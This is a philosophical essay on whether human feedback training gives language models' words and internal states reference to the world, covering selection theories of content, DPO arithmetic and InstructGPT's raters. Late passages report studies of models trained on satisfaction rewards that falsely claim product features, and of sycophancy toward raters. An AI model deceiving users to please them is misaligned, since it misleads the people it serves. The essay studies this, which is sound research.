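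Wheeler appeals to design instead of chains. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth without intending anything, because its designers made it to show the temperature. Wheeler thinks that developers likewise design language models to give true and relevant answers, and that when the design succeeds, the names in those answers refer. He uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do. On this view, if an accident assembled an exact duplicate of ChatGPT that no one had designed or trained on human writing, its sentences would not be true, because they would have no such function.

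Stone and Stojnić agree with Wheeler that chatbots' sentences have meaning but reject this kind of explanation. The designers of a bank's form letter decide where the customer's name goes and which record it comes from, so they can say in advance what any name there will refer to, even without knowing the customers. A chatbot usually has no such record to put into words. Its engineers set up an enormous process of numerical adjustment and have trouble analysing the result. No designer has decided what a name or a phrase like "those pieces" should refer to when the chatbot produces it.

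Wheeler could answer that developers have one very general intention, that the model's words should mean what they ordinarily mean in English. General intentions sometimes work, as in Stone and Stojnić's example of a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you", whose makers are addressing passing motorists they have never met. But there, the meaning of "you" and the presence of a reader determine who is addressed. For "Shakespeare", something has to connect the general intention to one particular poet, and the obvious candidate is the way people used the name in the training text.

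Wheeler accepts that the text matters, and describes a successful design as one that makes the system apply words as people did in the texts it learned from. This brings him close to Koch's view, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that what developers built keeps a name's use continuous. The designers' intention might then replace the one Kripke requires of a person who learns a name, while the text determines whom the name stands for.

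Raters don't obviously do either job, and Wheeler's argument gives them no role. If the bank hired someone to check whether its messages sounded friendly, that person's approval would influence which messages customers received, but not which Samuel a message was for.

### Whose intentions count in feedback training

Raters can do more than check for friendliness. Coyne distinguishes three roles they can play: applying the developers' standards (extension), supplying independent evidence (evidence) and deciding as representatives of the public (authority). He is writing about how developers should design training and doesn't discuss reference, so the consequences for reference have to be inferred from his distinctions. The coin detector helps with that inference.

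Raters can act as an extension of the developers when the question is "Which best fits company policy?" Developers can test the raters against their own answers, and they have no reason to keep a verdict they disagree with. Such a rater is like an inspector who tests vending machines for the franchise-holder, using a box of sample coins and a list of the ones to accept. The inspector's idea of what a quarter-balboa is makes no difference as long as the results match the list. If the machine's state is about quarter-balboas, that is because of the franchise-holder. Similarly, a model that learns from these ratings would get any new content from its developers, with the raters only passing it on.

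That is awkward for the reply from feedback, which started from what raters know about the world. It also faces the same problem as Wheeler. Developers may have a policy on medical advice, but they can't have formed a particular intention about every drug or village that a user might mention.

Raters' own knowledge matters more when their feedback is used as evidence. Coyne's example of a suitable question is "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" If a model recommends a dose of some medicine, the developers may not know whether the dose is right, but a rater who is a pharmacist does. Coyne thinks developers would be irrational to ignore such evidence and should choose raters for their expertise. Similarly, the franchise-holder might ask a coin dealer to pick the machine that best separates real quarter-balboas from fakes. The franchise-holder still decides what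 the machine is for, but the choice of machine depends on the dealer's experience with coins.

Whether the dealer contributes to the content of the machine's state depends on where that content comes from. If it comes from the intention behind the machine, the franchise-holder has already supplied it, and the dealer only makes the machine more accurate. If it comes from what the selection process responded to, the dealer does contribute, because without the dealer's knowledge the process might have favoured a machine that accepts fakes. Likewise, on a view like Wheeler's, the pharmacist improves the model's advice about a drug that its words already refer to. If selection determines content, the pharmacist's judgement may help make the model's words refer to the drug.

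Coyne also counts raters as giving evidence when they report what their community finds offensive. This evidence concerns people's attitudes, so the ratings would at most connect the model to those attitudes, not to the people or places that an offensive answer mentions. A rater may know the attitudes well but know nothing about those people or places.

Coyne compares a random or representative group of raters to a small legislature, whose decisions bind developers who have agreed to accept them. A single rater lacks this authority. The group can't vote to make "Canberra" refer to Sydney, at least not in the English that everyone else speaks, but it could decide, within reason, what the system should treat as harmful. Similarly, if Panama's coin users had the right to decide that the machine should accept old bus tokens, and did so, a token would stop counting as a slug. Raters with this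 kind of authority could therefore supply content themselves, though more plausibly for words like "harmful" than for names.

Actual training can mix these roles. Coyne thinks extension and evidence usually conflict, because raters can't follow both the developers' opinions and an independent standard where the two differ. He allows an exception when the developers want raters to follow the independent standard. The developers then set the task and the raters bring the knowledge, as with the franchise-holder and the coin dealer. But if the instructions are vague, some raters may guess what the company wants while others judge the facts for themselves. Their verdicts all go into the same reward model, so nobody could say whose intentions it reflects.

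Even clear intentions may not settle the matter. Dennett points out that someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and that the franchise-holder may be a fool. He thinks what a thing does well is often a better guide to its function than what its makers intended. Developers may likewise want true answers while their raters reward something else. Stone and Stojnić note that crowd workers often prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user. The developers' intention and the raters' choices are most likely to agree when raters judge only whether an answer is true.

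## Ratings for factual accuracy: the strongest case that feedback adds something

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a training process in which judges compare a model's answers and always prefer the one with more truth and less falsehood, regardless of tone or company policy. They use this example to argue that feedback can connect a model's internal states to the world. Their conclusion is stronger than the reply from feedback, which is that the model's words get their reference from the raters' words. They think that states inside the model come to represent things such as cities, and that the model's words are about those things because these states help produce the words.

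### Carrying information, and having the job of carrying it

The argument applies the selection account, which philosophers first developed to explain how states of animals can represent things. On this account, what a state represents depends on its function. The account's supporters usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection or a similar process favoured it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

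Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. Under the information condition, a state must carry information about a thing, as smoke does about the fire that causes it, and the system must use this information. Under the selection condition, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because the information it carries helps the system succeed.

The information condition is too weak by itself, because every effect carries information about its cause. It also leaves no room for error. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, but they can also fire at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which notched discs make people see the sides of a triangle that isn't there. If the cells' firing meant whatever caused it, it would mean "an edge or a drawing like this", and firing at the drawing would be correct. The selection condition allows for error. Evolution kept these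 cells because they responded to real edges, so their function is to signal edges, and they misrepresent when they fire without one.

Accepting a slug is a mistake for Dennett's coin detector only because of its owners' purposes. On the selection account, a history of selection can create the same kind of standard without anyone having a purpose.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the information condition through people. The people who wrote the training text perceived and acted on the world, and their writing reflects what they found. A model therefore receives and passes on what people know, much like someone who has only read about enriched uranium. In their 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the two differ substantially because a person also has direct contact with many other things, while a text-trained model depends on human intermediaries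 for everything.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points to a difficulty with such indirect links. People often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This would be a serious problem if the model's state had to mean "coconut here now", as the coin detector's state means "US quarter here now". But a model needs information about lasting facts to answer geography questions, such as which city is Australia's capital, and text by people who knew those facts contains plenty of it.

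The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière require a process that keeps states because of what those states indicate about the world, but pretraining keeps whatever helps the model predict the next piece of text.

### One comparison under DPO

In their example, the model has already been through pretraining and some practice at following instructions. Judges then rank its answers only for truth, and developers use the rankings to adjust it by DPO, the method without a separate reward model. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this in words. Written out, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for one comparison is:

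loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log( p(w) / p₀(w) ) − log( p(l) / p₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the winning answer and l is the losing one. The model currently gives the winning answer probability p(w), and before DPO began it gave that answer probability p₀(w). The probabilities p(l) and p₀(l) are defined the same way for the losing answer. Developers choose the positive number β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

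Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model starts with a probability of 0.30 for "Canberra" and 0.60 for "Sydney". The judges prefer "Canberra". At the start, the current probabilities equal the old ones, so both ratios are 1 and both log-ratios are 0. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

Any other pair of answers would start with the same loss, because the loss depends only on how far the probabilities have moved. The model begins by favouring the false answer two to one. Training reduces the loss by changing the weights so that "Canberra" becomes more probable relative to "Sydney". If the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.45 and that of "Sydney" falls to 0.40, the log-ratios are about 0.41 and −0.41. With β at 0.1, the loss is about 0.653.

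No term in the formula stands for Australia or its capital. If the judges had preferred "Sydney", the same calculation would have pushed the model toward that answer. The facts matter only because they affect which answer the judges choose.

Over many comparisons, though, the winning answers are truer than the losing ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training therefore favours internal states that carry information about the world, because these states help the model give answers the judges prefer. Carrying that information becomes the states' function. If the model later answers "Sydney", something in it has failed to perform its function, just as a visual cell fails when it signals an edge that isn't there. A model that sometimes makes things up can therefore still represent the world.

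They think accuracy is just the clearest case, and that ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness involve the world too, since whether advice helps someone depends on what happens when they follow it. In a footnote, they limit the argument to the domains in which the feedback emphasised accuracy.

This restriction brings back the problem of "Marlowe", the name that never came up in a comparison. If feedback strengthened a separate association for each fact, it gave no new function to whatever the model uses to answer questions about Marlowe. If it strengthened something more general, such as a mechanism for finding what the training text implies about a named person, the new function could extend to Marlowe, just as a newborn animal's heart already has the function of pumping blood. The philosophical argument can't settle which of these happens, because that depends on how the model works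 inside.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion about feedback from a different theory of representation. On this theory, a structure inside a system represents a structure in the world if the system's success depends on how well the two match, as a traveller's success depends on how well a map matches the roads. Whatever shaped the system's behaviour determines what counts as success. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, and they kept this habit because most of those things were flies, which they can eat, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

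Williams applies the same test to language models. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text even when that continuation is false, whereas raters can mark an answer down because it is false. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that nobody has retrained also says "Warsaw". This answer is still a success if the model's task is to predict what people write, but a failure if feedback has given it the task of naming capitals correctly. Two models could therefore give the same answer, and one would be wrong only because of how it was trained.

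### What pretraining might do without raters

If pretraining gave a model no states about the world, feedback for accuracy would add something it lacked. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a model such as GPT-3 could represent the words "skin" and "rash" but not skin or rashes, because its only function was to continue text. Butlin thought a medical chatbot could represent rashes, because its success would depend on what was wrong with the patient. GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, but Butlin didn't think this showed that it represented the world, since true sentences also tend to be common ones.

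People could put GPT-3 to other uses, but for Butlin those uses could not determine what its states represent, because only the functions that guided how a system was made can do that. Dennett's machine in Panama gets a new meaning when someone merely chooses it for a new job, but on Butlin's view that choice would not be enough. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified the position on language models.

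Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar result for one algorithm that learns a vector for each word. On the version of the selection account that Mallory uses, these vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more optimistic. They compare a trained model's weights to structures shaped by evolution, and argue that models build internal representations of things like the state of a game because this helps them with their task.

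Coelho Mollo and Millière take a position between these. They claim, tentatively and only for limited domains, that pretraining can give a model's internal states a function involving the world. They reason that there are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. Nanda and colleagues later found that its internal vectors encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the perspective of the player about to move. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to match the altered board. The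 model was therefore using the encoding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training had kept it because it tracked the board.

Othello is an unusually favourable case. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that the list of moves so far determines the whole position, and the position determines which moves are legal. The text leaves out nothing that matters, whereas writing about medicines leaves out a great deal, including everything nobody has yet observed. It is also debatable whether an Othello position is something beyond the text, since the moves fix it completely. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves contrast games with the messy, open-ended text that language models mostly learn from.

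A model might still use information about the world to predict text. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. But it might also rely only on which names tend to occur together, and we may not be able to tell from the answers alone which method it uses.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so the pattern of which words occur together differs from the pattern of which cities are capitals of which countries. Researchers could adjust a model's internal vectors to match one pattern or the other more closely, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. They would measure performance by how well the model predicts text if it has only been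 pretrained, and by how often its answers are true if it has also been trained on feedback for accuracy.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to this. They found that the vectors two models produced for city names contained information about latitude and longitude. When they pushed the vectors away from the values that matched a city's real position, the models became much worse at identifying which country the city was in. But neither model had received human feedback, and, as Williams notes, the researchers didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing patterns of words. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models use something like a map, but it doesn't show whether that map is of the world or of the way people write about it.

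Coelho Mollo and Millière are willing to accept that two models with identical weights could represent different things. They imagine one model trained with pretraining and feedback, and another that reaches the same weights through pretraining alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. Any states that get their function from feedback in the first model would lack that function in the second. As with English*, nobody could find the difference by examining the weights.

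This makes feedback decisive, which Grindrod finds odd given how little it contributes to a model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states represent anything is a separate question from how impressive the system is. Quite simple animals have states that represent things, and a very capable system might have none.

Their answer removes the oddness, but one could still doubt that feedback does enough. Pretraining may already have produced a state that links Australia with Canberra, and DPO may only make the model rely on it more. On the selection account, however, that added reliance can be enough to give the state a function. Natural selection doesn't produce the mutations it favours either. A state's function depends on why a process kept it, and judges who care only about truth supply a new reason for keeping this one.

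### The frog and the rater

Cojocariu (2023), a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that the selection account works for frogs because of something language models lack. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article answers the 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) Cojocariu accepts that training is a real process of selection, and asks what it selects for.

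A frog goes hungry if its detector fires at shadows, because the world the detector represents also determines whether the frog survives. The frog is in contact with that world through its own body. When developers train a language model, the judges have this contact instead. A judge reads some text, compares it with beliefs based on experience, and gives a verdict. The model receives only a signal that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the connection to the world stays with the judge, and that the model only learns to satisfy people who have it.

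This objection combines two complaints, that the standard the model has to meet is someone else's and that the model has no contact with what it represents. The first is weaker than it looks, because a standard of success can come from someone else and still help to give a state its content. For example, explosives are of no use to a dog trained to find them, and its handler decides when it has earned a reward. Yet the dog's trained response seems to be about explosives, and the dog makes a mistake if it responds to a suitcase that contains none.

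The dog can smell the explosives, however, while a model trained on text has no direct contact with cities. Cojocariu stresses that a fly controls what happens in the frog's detector at that moment, so the firing stops if someone removes the fly. Canberra has no similar connection to a language model.

Cojocariu imagines people who settle on Mars and take along a model trained on Earth. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a deadly near-vacuum instead of open air. "Heavy" and "light" change meaning because gravity is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth, and talk about the weather turns from rain to dust storms. The model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself, and says they would begin to change only when new text by the settlers entered its training data.

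But a doctor on Earth could make the same mistake in a letter to a patient on Mars. The letter would give terrible advice because its words would have their usual meaning and the advice wouldn't suit conditions on Mars. Reynolds's distinction between having content and being able to correct new errors explains what is wrong in both cases. After training ends, new facts reach the model only if someone supplies them, for instance through a search tool. This makes the model unreliable about anything that has changed, but what its states already represent is a separate question.

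Cojocariu also overlooks the settlers' ratings. Suppose they compare two of the model's suggestions for someone who feels stressed, "Step outside for some fresh air" and "Sit in the greenhouse for a while", and choose the greenhouse. A few thousand choices like this could change the model's behaviour even if no settler had written about life on Mars. The Martian atmosphere would be part of the explanation, because it is why the settlers reject the first suggestion. In this small case, feedback can pass on something about the world that isn't in the training text. Cojocariu could still say that the model has only learned which suggestions the settlers like.

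The dispute is then about whether content has to begin with experience. Cojocariu thinks it does. A child who learns the word "cat" has already met cats, and the word attaches to what the child has built up from seeing, touching and perhaps fearing them. A model has only the word's relations to other words. On this view, no amount of selection could supply what the model lacks, and even the frog is connected with flies through its bodily engagement with them, which the selection account merely describes.

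Coelho Mollo and Millière reject this starting point. They discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks instructions into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot moves among real objects, but nobody trains the language model on whether its plans worked, so they hold that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. On the selection account, a chatbot with feedback for accuracy is better off than SayCan's model, whereas the reverse would be true if contact with the world were enough.

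Cojocariu's objection is therefore a reason to prefer a different theory more than a problem within the selection account. People who think that reference requires experience will find it convincing. But they need to explain how someone can refer to uranium, or to a city on another continent, without having experienced it. The natural answer is that the person has experienced other things and can connect the new word to them. That answer requires only that a person has experienced some things, which is a much weaker requirement than contact with everything the person can talk about.

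### Facts, beliefs or approval

Another objection accepts the selection account. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that states in a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly says that a pretrained model in effect predicts which words are likely to come next, and that feedback restricts the prediction to words that users and raters would approve of. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, holds that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed.

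The comparison with the frog creates a difficulty here. A frog gets no nourishment from swallowing a speck of dirt, but a model whose false answer convinces a judge gets the same reward as it would for a true one, because the reward depends on the judge's approval. Reynolds makes a similar point about flattery, saying that a model can become very good at tracking what raters approve of while its statements become less accurate.

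If judges always choose the truer answer, their ratings fit all of these descriptions, because their approval, their beliefs and the facts all point to "Canberra". A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the facts explain the approval and the beliefs. If a thousand judges who have never met all prefer "Canberra", the obvious explanation is that Canberra is the capital and they have all learned this. The facts shape the model through the judges, much as they shape a pupil through a teacher.

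This reply is plausible for geography, but it would be less plausible for a subject on which the judges agreed because they had all absorbed the same fashionable opinion. Their beliefs, rather than the facts, would then explain their verdicts, and the model's states might likewise be about those beliefs. What feedback gives a model may therefore vary by topic, depending on what determines the judges' verdicts.

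Coelho Mollo and Millière regard theories of content as scientific theories, whose purpose is to explain how systems behave, and think the traditional worry about pinning down a single exact content is misguided. That view is reasonable when the question is what a visual cell represents, but less satisfying when the question is whether "Canberra" in a model's answer refers to a city or to whatever raters believe is a city.

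As the example of the dog suggests, the selection account gives us no reason to say that the model's states lack content because the standard comes from the judges. But Coelho Mollo and Millière can't call that content original under their own theory. They hold that the most basic representations must get their content from relations that don't already involve meaning, and judges can rank answers for truth only because they understand them. Any content that arises in this way is derived, because it depends on content that the judges already had. They accept this, and compare such states to human words, which owe their meaning to people's beliefs and intentions but don't need an outside interpreter.

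The content would therefore be derived from others, like a person's concept of uranium, but would still belong to the model. Cojocariu compares a language model to a map drawn from other maps. Such a map can be accurate about land its maker never visited, but it doesn't use its own lines and depends on people to read it. A model, however, uses its internal states to produce answers, and it has those states partly because the answers were true. This is the best reason to think that feedback for accuracy can give a model something a map lacks.

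Feedback on accuracy may not give the model's words the same reference as the raters' words. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may represent features of the world that match no human concept, because training puts the model under unusual pressures. They also hold that the meaning of a model's words comes from the states that produce them, and that readers can misinterpret those words. If both claims are right, a model could answer "Canberra" because of a state that tracks something slightly different from the city, and a rater who took the word in its ordinary sense would still reward the answer.

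## What the raters of InstructGPT passed on to the model

The judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example care only about truth, but real raters have to weigh several things at once. OpenAI used the term InstructGPT for a version of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports in detail who InstructGPT's raters were and what they did, and how the model's answers changed.

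### The raters and their work

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers looked for people who could spot sensitive text, ranked outputs much as they did, and wrote careful answers to delicate prompts. None of the selection criteria specifically concerned knowledge of a subject such as geography or medicine. Among the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

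Raters had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted. They skipped prompts that were very unclear, and generally had to skip those that needed expertise they lacked. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater, to save money.

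The researchers also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. In Coyne's terms, the raters' work looks mostly like extension, since they applied the developers' standards to new cases. But they also had to use their own knowledge, for example to judge whether an answer was accurate.

The training had three stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | What the raters contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | The answers, and most of the prompts |
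| Rankings | 33,207 | An order of preference among four to nine of the model's answers, and a fifth of the prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing directly |

In the last stage, the model wrote about 256,000 answers to customers' prompts, and the reward model scored them. The researchers also mixed in eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining text for every scored answer, because without them the model got worse at some of its earlier tasks.

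Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, are less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the improvement small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. These figures all compare GPT-3 with models trained on both demonstrations and rankings, so they don't show the effect of the rankings alone.

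### Writing an answer and choosing one

Ouyang and colleagues give "Who built the statue of liberty?" as a sample prompt. Suppose a rater writes the demonstration "Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it." The rater uses the name to refer to the sculptor, and the model learns to predict the rater's words just as it learned to predict other people's words in pretraining. If text can pass on the reference of a name, a demonstration can too. If a rater mentioned a village that appears nowhere in the pretraining text, the model would have the village's name only from the rater.

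But demonstrations don't give the reply from feedback a separate argument, because someone who thinks that a model can't pick up the reference of "Bartholdi" by predicting the name in a biography will think the same about predicting it in a demonstration. The training set also contained only about 550,000 tokens of demonstrations, or roughly four novels. They averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by raters and 88 for prompts from customers.

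Raters write nothing when they rank answers. The model might produce several answers, including "Gustave Eiffel designed it alone" and "Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it", and the rater puts the one about Bartholdi first. The name came from the model, though in other cases it might come from the customer who wrote the prompt. Rankings can therefore pass on reference only if a rater can pass on a name's reference by approving someone else's use of it.

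Choosing a word can be a way of using it. Suppose a kidnapper cuts "Smith" out of a newspaper article about a cricketer and pastes it into a ransom note. The kidnapper didn't write the word, but in the note it refers to the Smith tied up in the cellar. The kidnapper's intention seems to be enough to make it refer to him, even though the journalist used it to refer to the cricketer.

A rater who ranks an answer first is telling the developers which answer would serve a customer best, whereas the kidnapper is telling Smith's family something about Smith. Often the rater has no fact to report. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text such as stories or advertisements, and only 12% were open questions like the one about the statue. The instructions for the final evaluation mention a story that begins "There once was a wise frog named Julius". A rater who picks the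 best continuation may approve a dozen uses of "Julius" without referring to any frog.

Even if approval gave a name its reference in the answer the rater chose, users see later answers that no rater has read. A defender of the reply could rightly say that the earlier approvals made these answers the way they are. But the approvals then matter as causes that shape the model, as they do on the selection account, and no longer as a way for raters to use names.

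The ratings' effect on the model's manner is easier to see. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and will pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, before mentioning that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If "pumpkin" refers to pumpkins in InstructGPT's answer, it presumably also did in GPT-3's, even though that answer was badly wrong about them.

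### How much information the rankings contain

There are 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways to order nine answers. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice between equally likely options, so a ranking of nine answers contains at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits. Rankings for 33,207 prompts therefore contain at most about 613,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of some 13,000 words.

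The true figure depends on details that this calculation leaves out. Raters often ranked fewer than nine answers, and four answers have only 24 possible orders. If every ranking had covered four answers, the total would be at most 19 kilobytes. But raters could also declare ties, which allows 7,087,261 ways to rank nine answers and raises the limit to 22.8 bits per ranking and 94 kilobytes in total. A ranking contains less information if it is easy to predict, for instance because one answer is gibberish and obviously belongs last.

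Coelho Mollo and Millière write that leading models are pretrained on hundreds of billions of words. Even if a model could learn only one bit from each word, 100 billion words would provide 12.5 gigabytes, more than 130,000 times the highest estimate for the rankings. The difference in computation is smaller but still large. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) to train GPT-3 and 60 to turn it into the largest InstructGPT model.

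These numbers show that the rankings can't have specified separately what each name refers to. If specifying what one name refers to means picking out one thing from a million, it takes about 20 bits. The rankings could then cover fewer than 38,000 names, even if they contained information about nothing else.

But the amount of information in the rankings doesn't settle whether they contributed to reference. If a registrar reads out three possible names for a baby and the mother nods at the second, her nod contains less than two bits of information, but from then on the name refers to her child. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think that if a model had got its weights by pure chance, even a short period of fine-tuning would begin to give it functions that involve the world.

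The mother's nod can name the baby because the baby is in the room and everybody understands that she is choosing what to call it. Nobody asked InstructGPT's raters what "Canberra" should refer to. They took the word in its usual sense and said which answer was better. Their rankings could therefore change what a model does with a name, but a ranking doesn't settle what the name refers to, even if it is as brief as the nod.

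### How feedback training has changed since 2022

Coyne still describes RLHF as the dominant method in 2026 and says DPO is becoming more popular. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes changes in where feedback comes from, such as having a model supply it, from changes in how training uses feedback, such as DPO.

Developers can now choose among many variants. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compare PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, with DPO and four newer methods, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO. KTO, for example, doesn't need a comparison between answers, only a verdict on whether a single answer is desirable, which contains at most one bit. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a test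 of whether code works, replaces the rater.

All of these methods change the weights of a pretrained model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against thinking of this as a thin filter over an unchanged core, since the same weights also hold the model's knowledge. But changing the weights need not create new states that track facts.

### Whether states that track truth come before feedback

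Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Probes can separate true statements from false ones in many models, including models trained without human feedback.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest that predicting text could produce this ability because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. If a passage says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this as false can give a higher probability to a continuation that says the Earth is flat.

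A test of the idea used small models and artificial text. Each sequence paired two subjects with an attribute each, such as the capital of France with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". In some sequences, random attributes replaced both correct ones. The models first memorised the correct pairs and then, more slowly, began to separate true sequences from false ones.

Suppose 80% of sequences are true and there are very many possible attributes. A model that doesn't use the first pair can give the correct second attribute a probability of only about 0.8. A model that detects whether the first pair is true can also predict whether the second will be. On average, this lowers its loss on each second attribute by −0.8 × log₂(0.8) − 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.72 bits. Training on text alone therefore favours a state that separates truth from falsehood.

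However, a "true" attribute in this experiment is the one that most often accompanies a subject in the training text. If most of the text said that Sydney was Australia's capital, the same process would mark that sentence as true. The experiment shows that a state can separate what the text usually says from what it rarely says, but not that it tracks the facts. In Williams's example of the Polish capital, such a state would still favour Warsaw.

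Evidence also suggests that these states survive later training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions that had been through all the later training stages. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the model's internal vectors one at a time with those for "The city of Paris is in France". If a replacement pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the vector in that position carried relevant information. For Llama-3.1-8B, the map of important positions was almost the same before and after later training, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

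Du and colleagues also subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction that separates the two. A probe using the pretrained model's direction recognised true statements about cities in the final model 96% of the time, compared with 95% for a probe using the final model's own direction.

The later training evidently changed how the model refuses requests much more than how it separates true from false. When the researchers added the final model's refusal direction to its internal vectors, it refused every harmless request they tried. Adding the pretrained model's refusal direction instead made it refuse only 8% of them.

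This comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings because the final models had also learned from demonstrations. Sinha and colleagues came closer by starting with models that could already follow instructions and training them further on preferences alone. They then measured how easily a probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. PPO and SimPO left this largely unchanged, KTO and GRPO made it easier, and DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models. The effect of feedback therefore depends on the method and the model. But the probe tested for preference rather than truth, and the starting models had probably already been through some preference training.

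Other work suggests that later training can add something to a pretrained model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a small pretrained model with its chat version and looked for features, meaning recurring patterns in the internal vectors, that only the chat version had. One such feature became active when a user stated something false. It may not be a new state for tracking truth, because the researchers can't tell whether chat training created these features or shifted existing ones. They also found that an earlier version of their technique had wrongly classified many shared features as specific to the chat model.

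Even if feedback doesn't create states that track truth, it can change how the model uses them. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied a simulated shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it 12% of the time before feedback training, and 68% of the time after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The statistical association between the facts and the assistant's claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

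Liang and colleagues estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. These estimates changed less than the model's claims did, and the researchers conclude that it had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports similar evidence from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Probes fixed before training could still detect the truth in models that had come to give the same verdict every time.

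*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that pretraining will often produce models whose confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right. The theory doesn't predict this match after RLHF or DPO, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Could keeping a state be enough?

Together, these studies make it unlikely that feedback creates most of the states that separate truth from falsehood. But on the selection account, a state's function depends on why training kept it, so feedback may not need to create a state to give it a function. Feathers probably kept the ancestors of birds warm before any of them could fly, but birds still have long wing feathers partly because they use them to fly, so those feathers are now for flying. Likewise, a state that first helped the model predict text could gain a further function if feedback kept it because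 it helped the model answer accurately.

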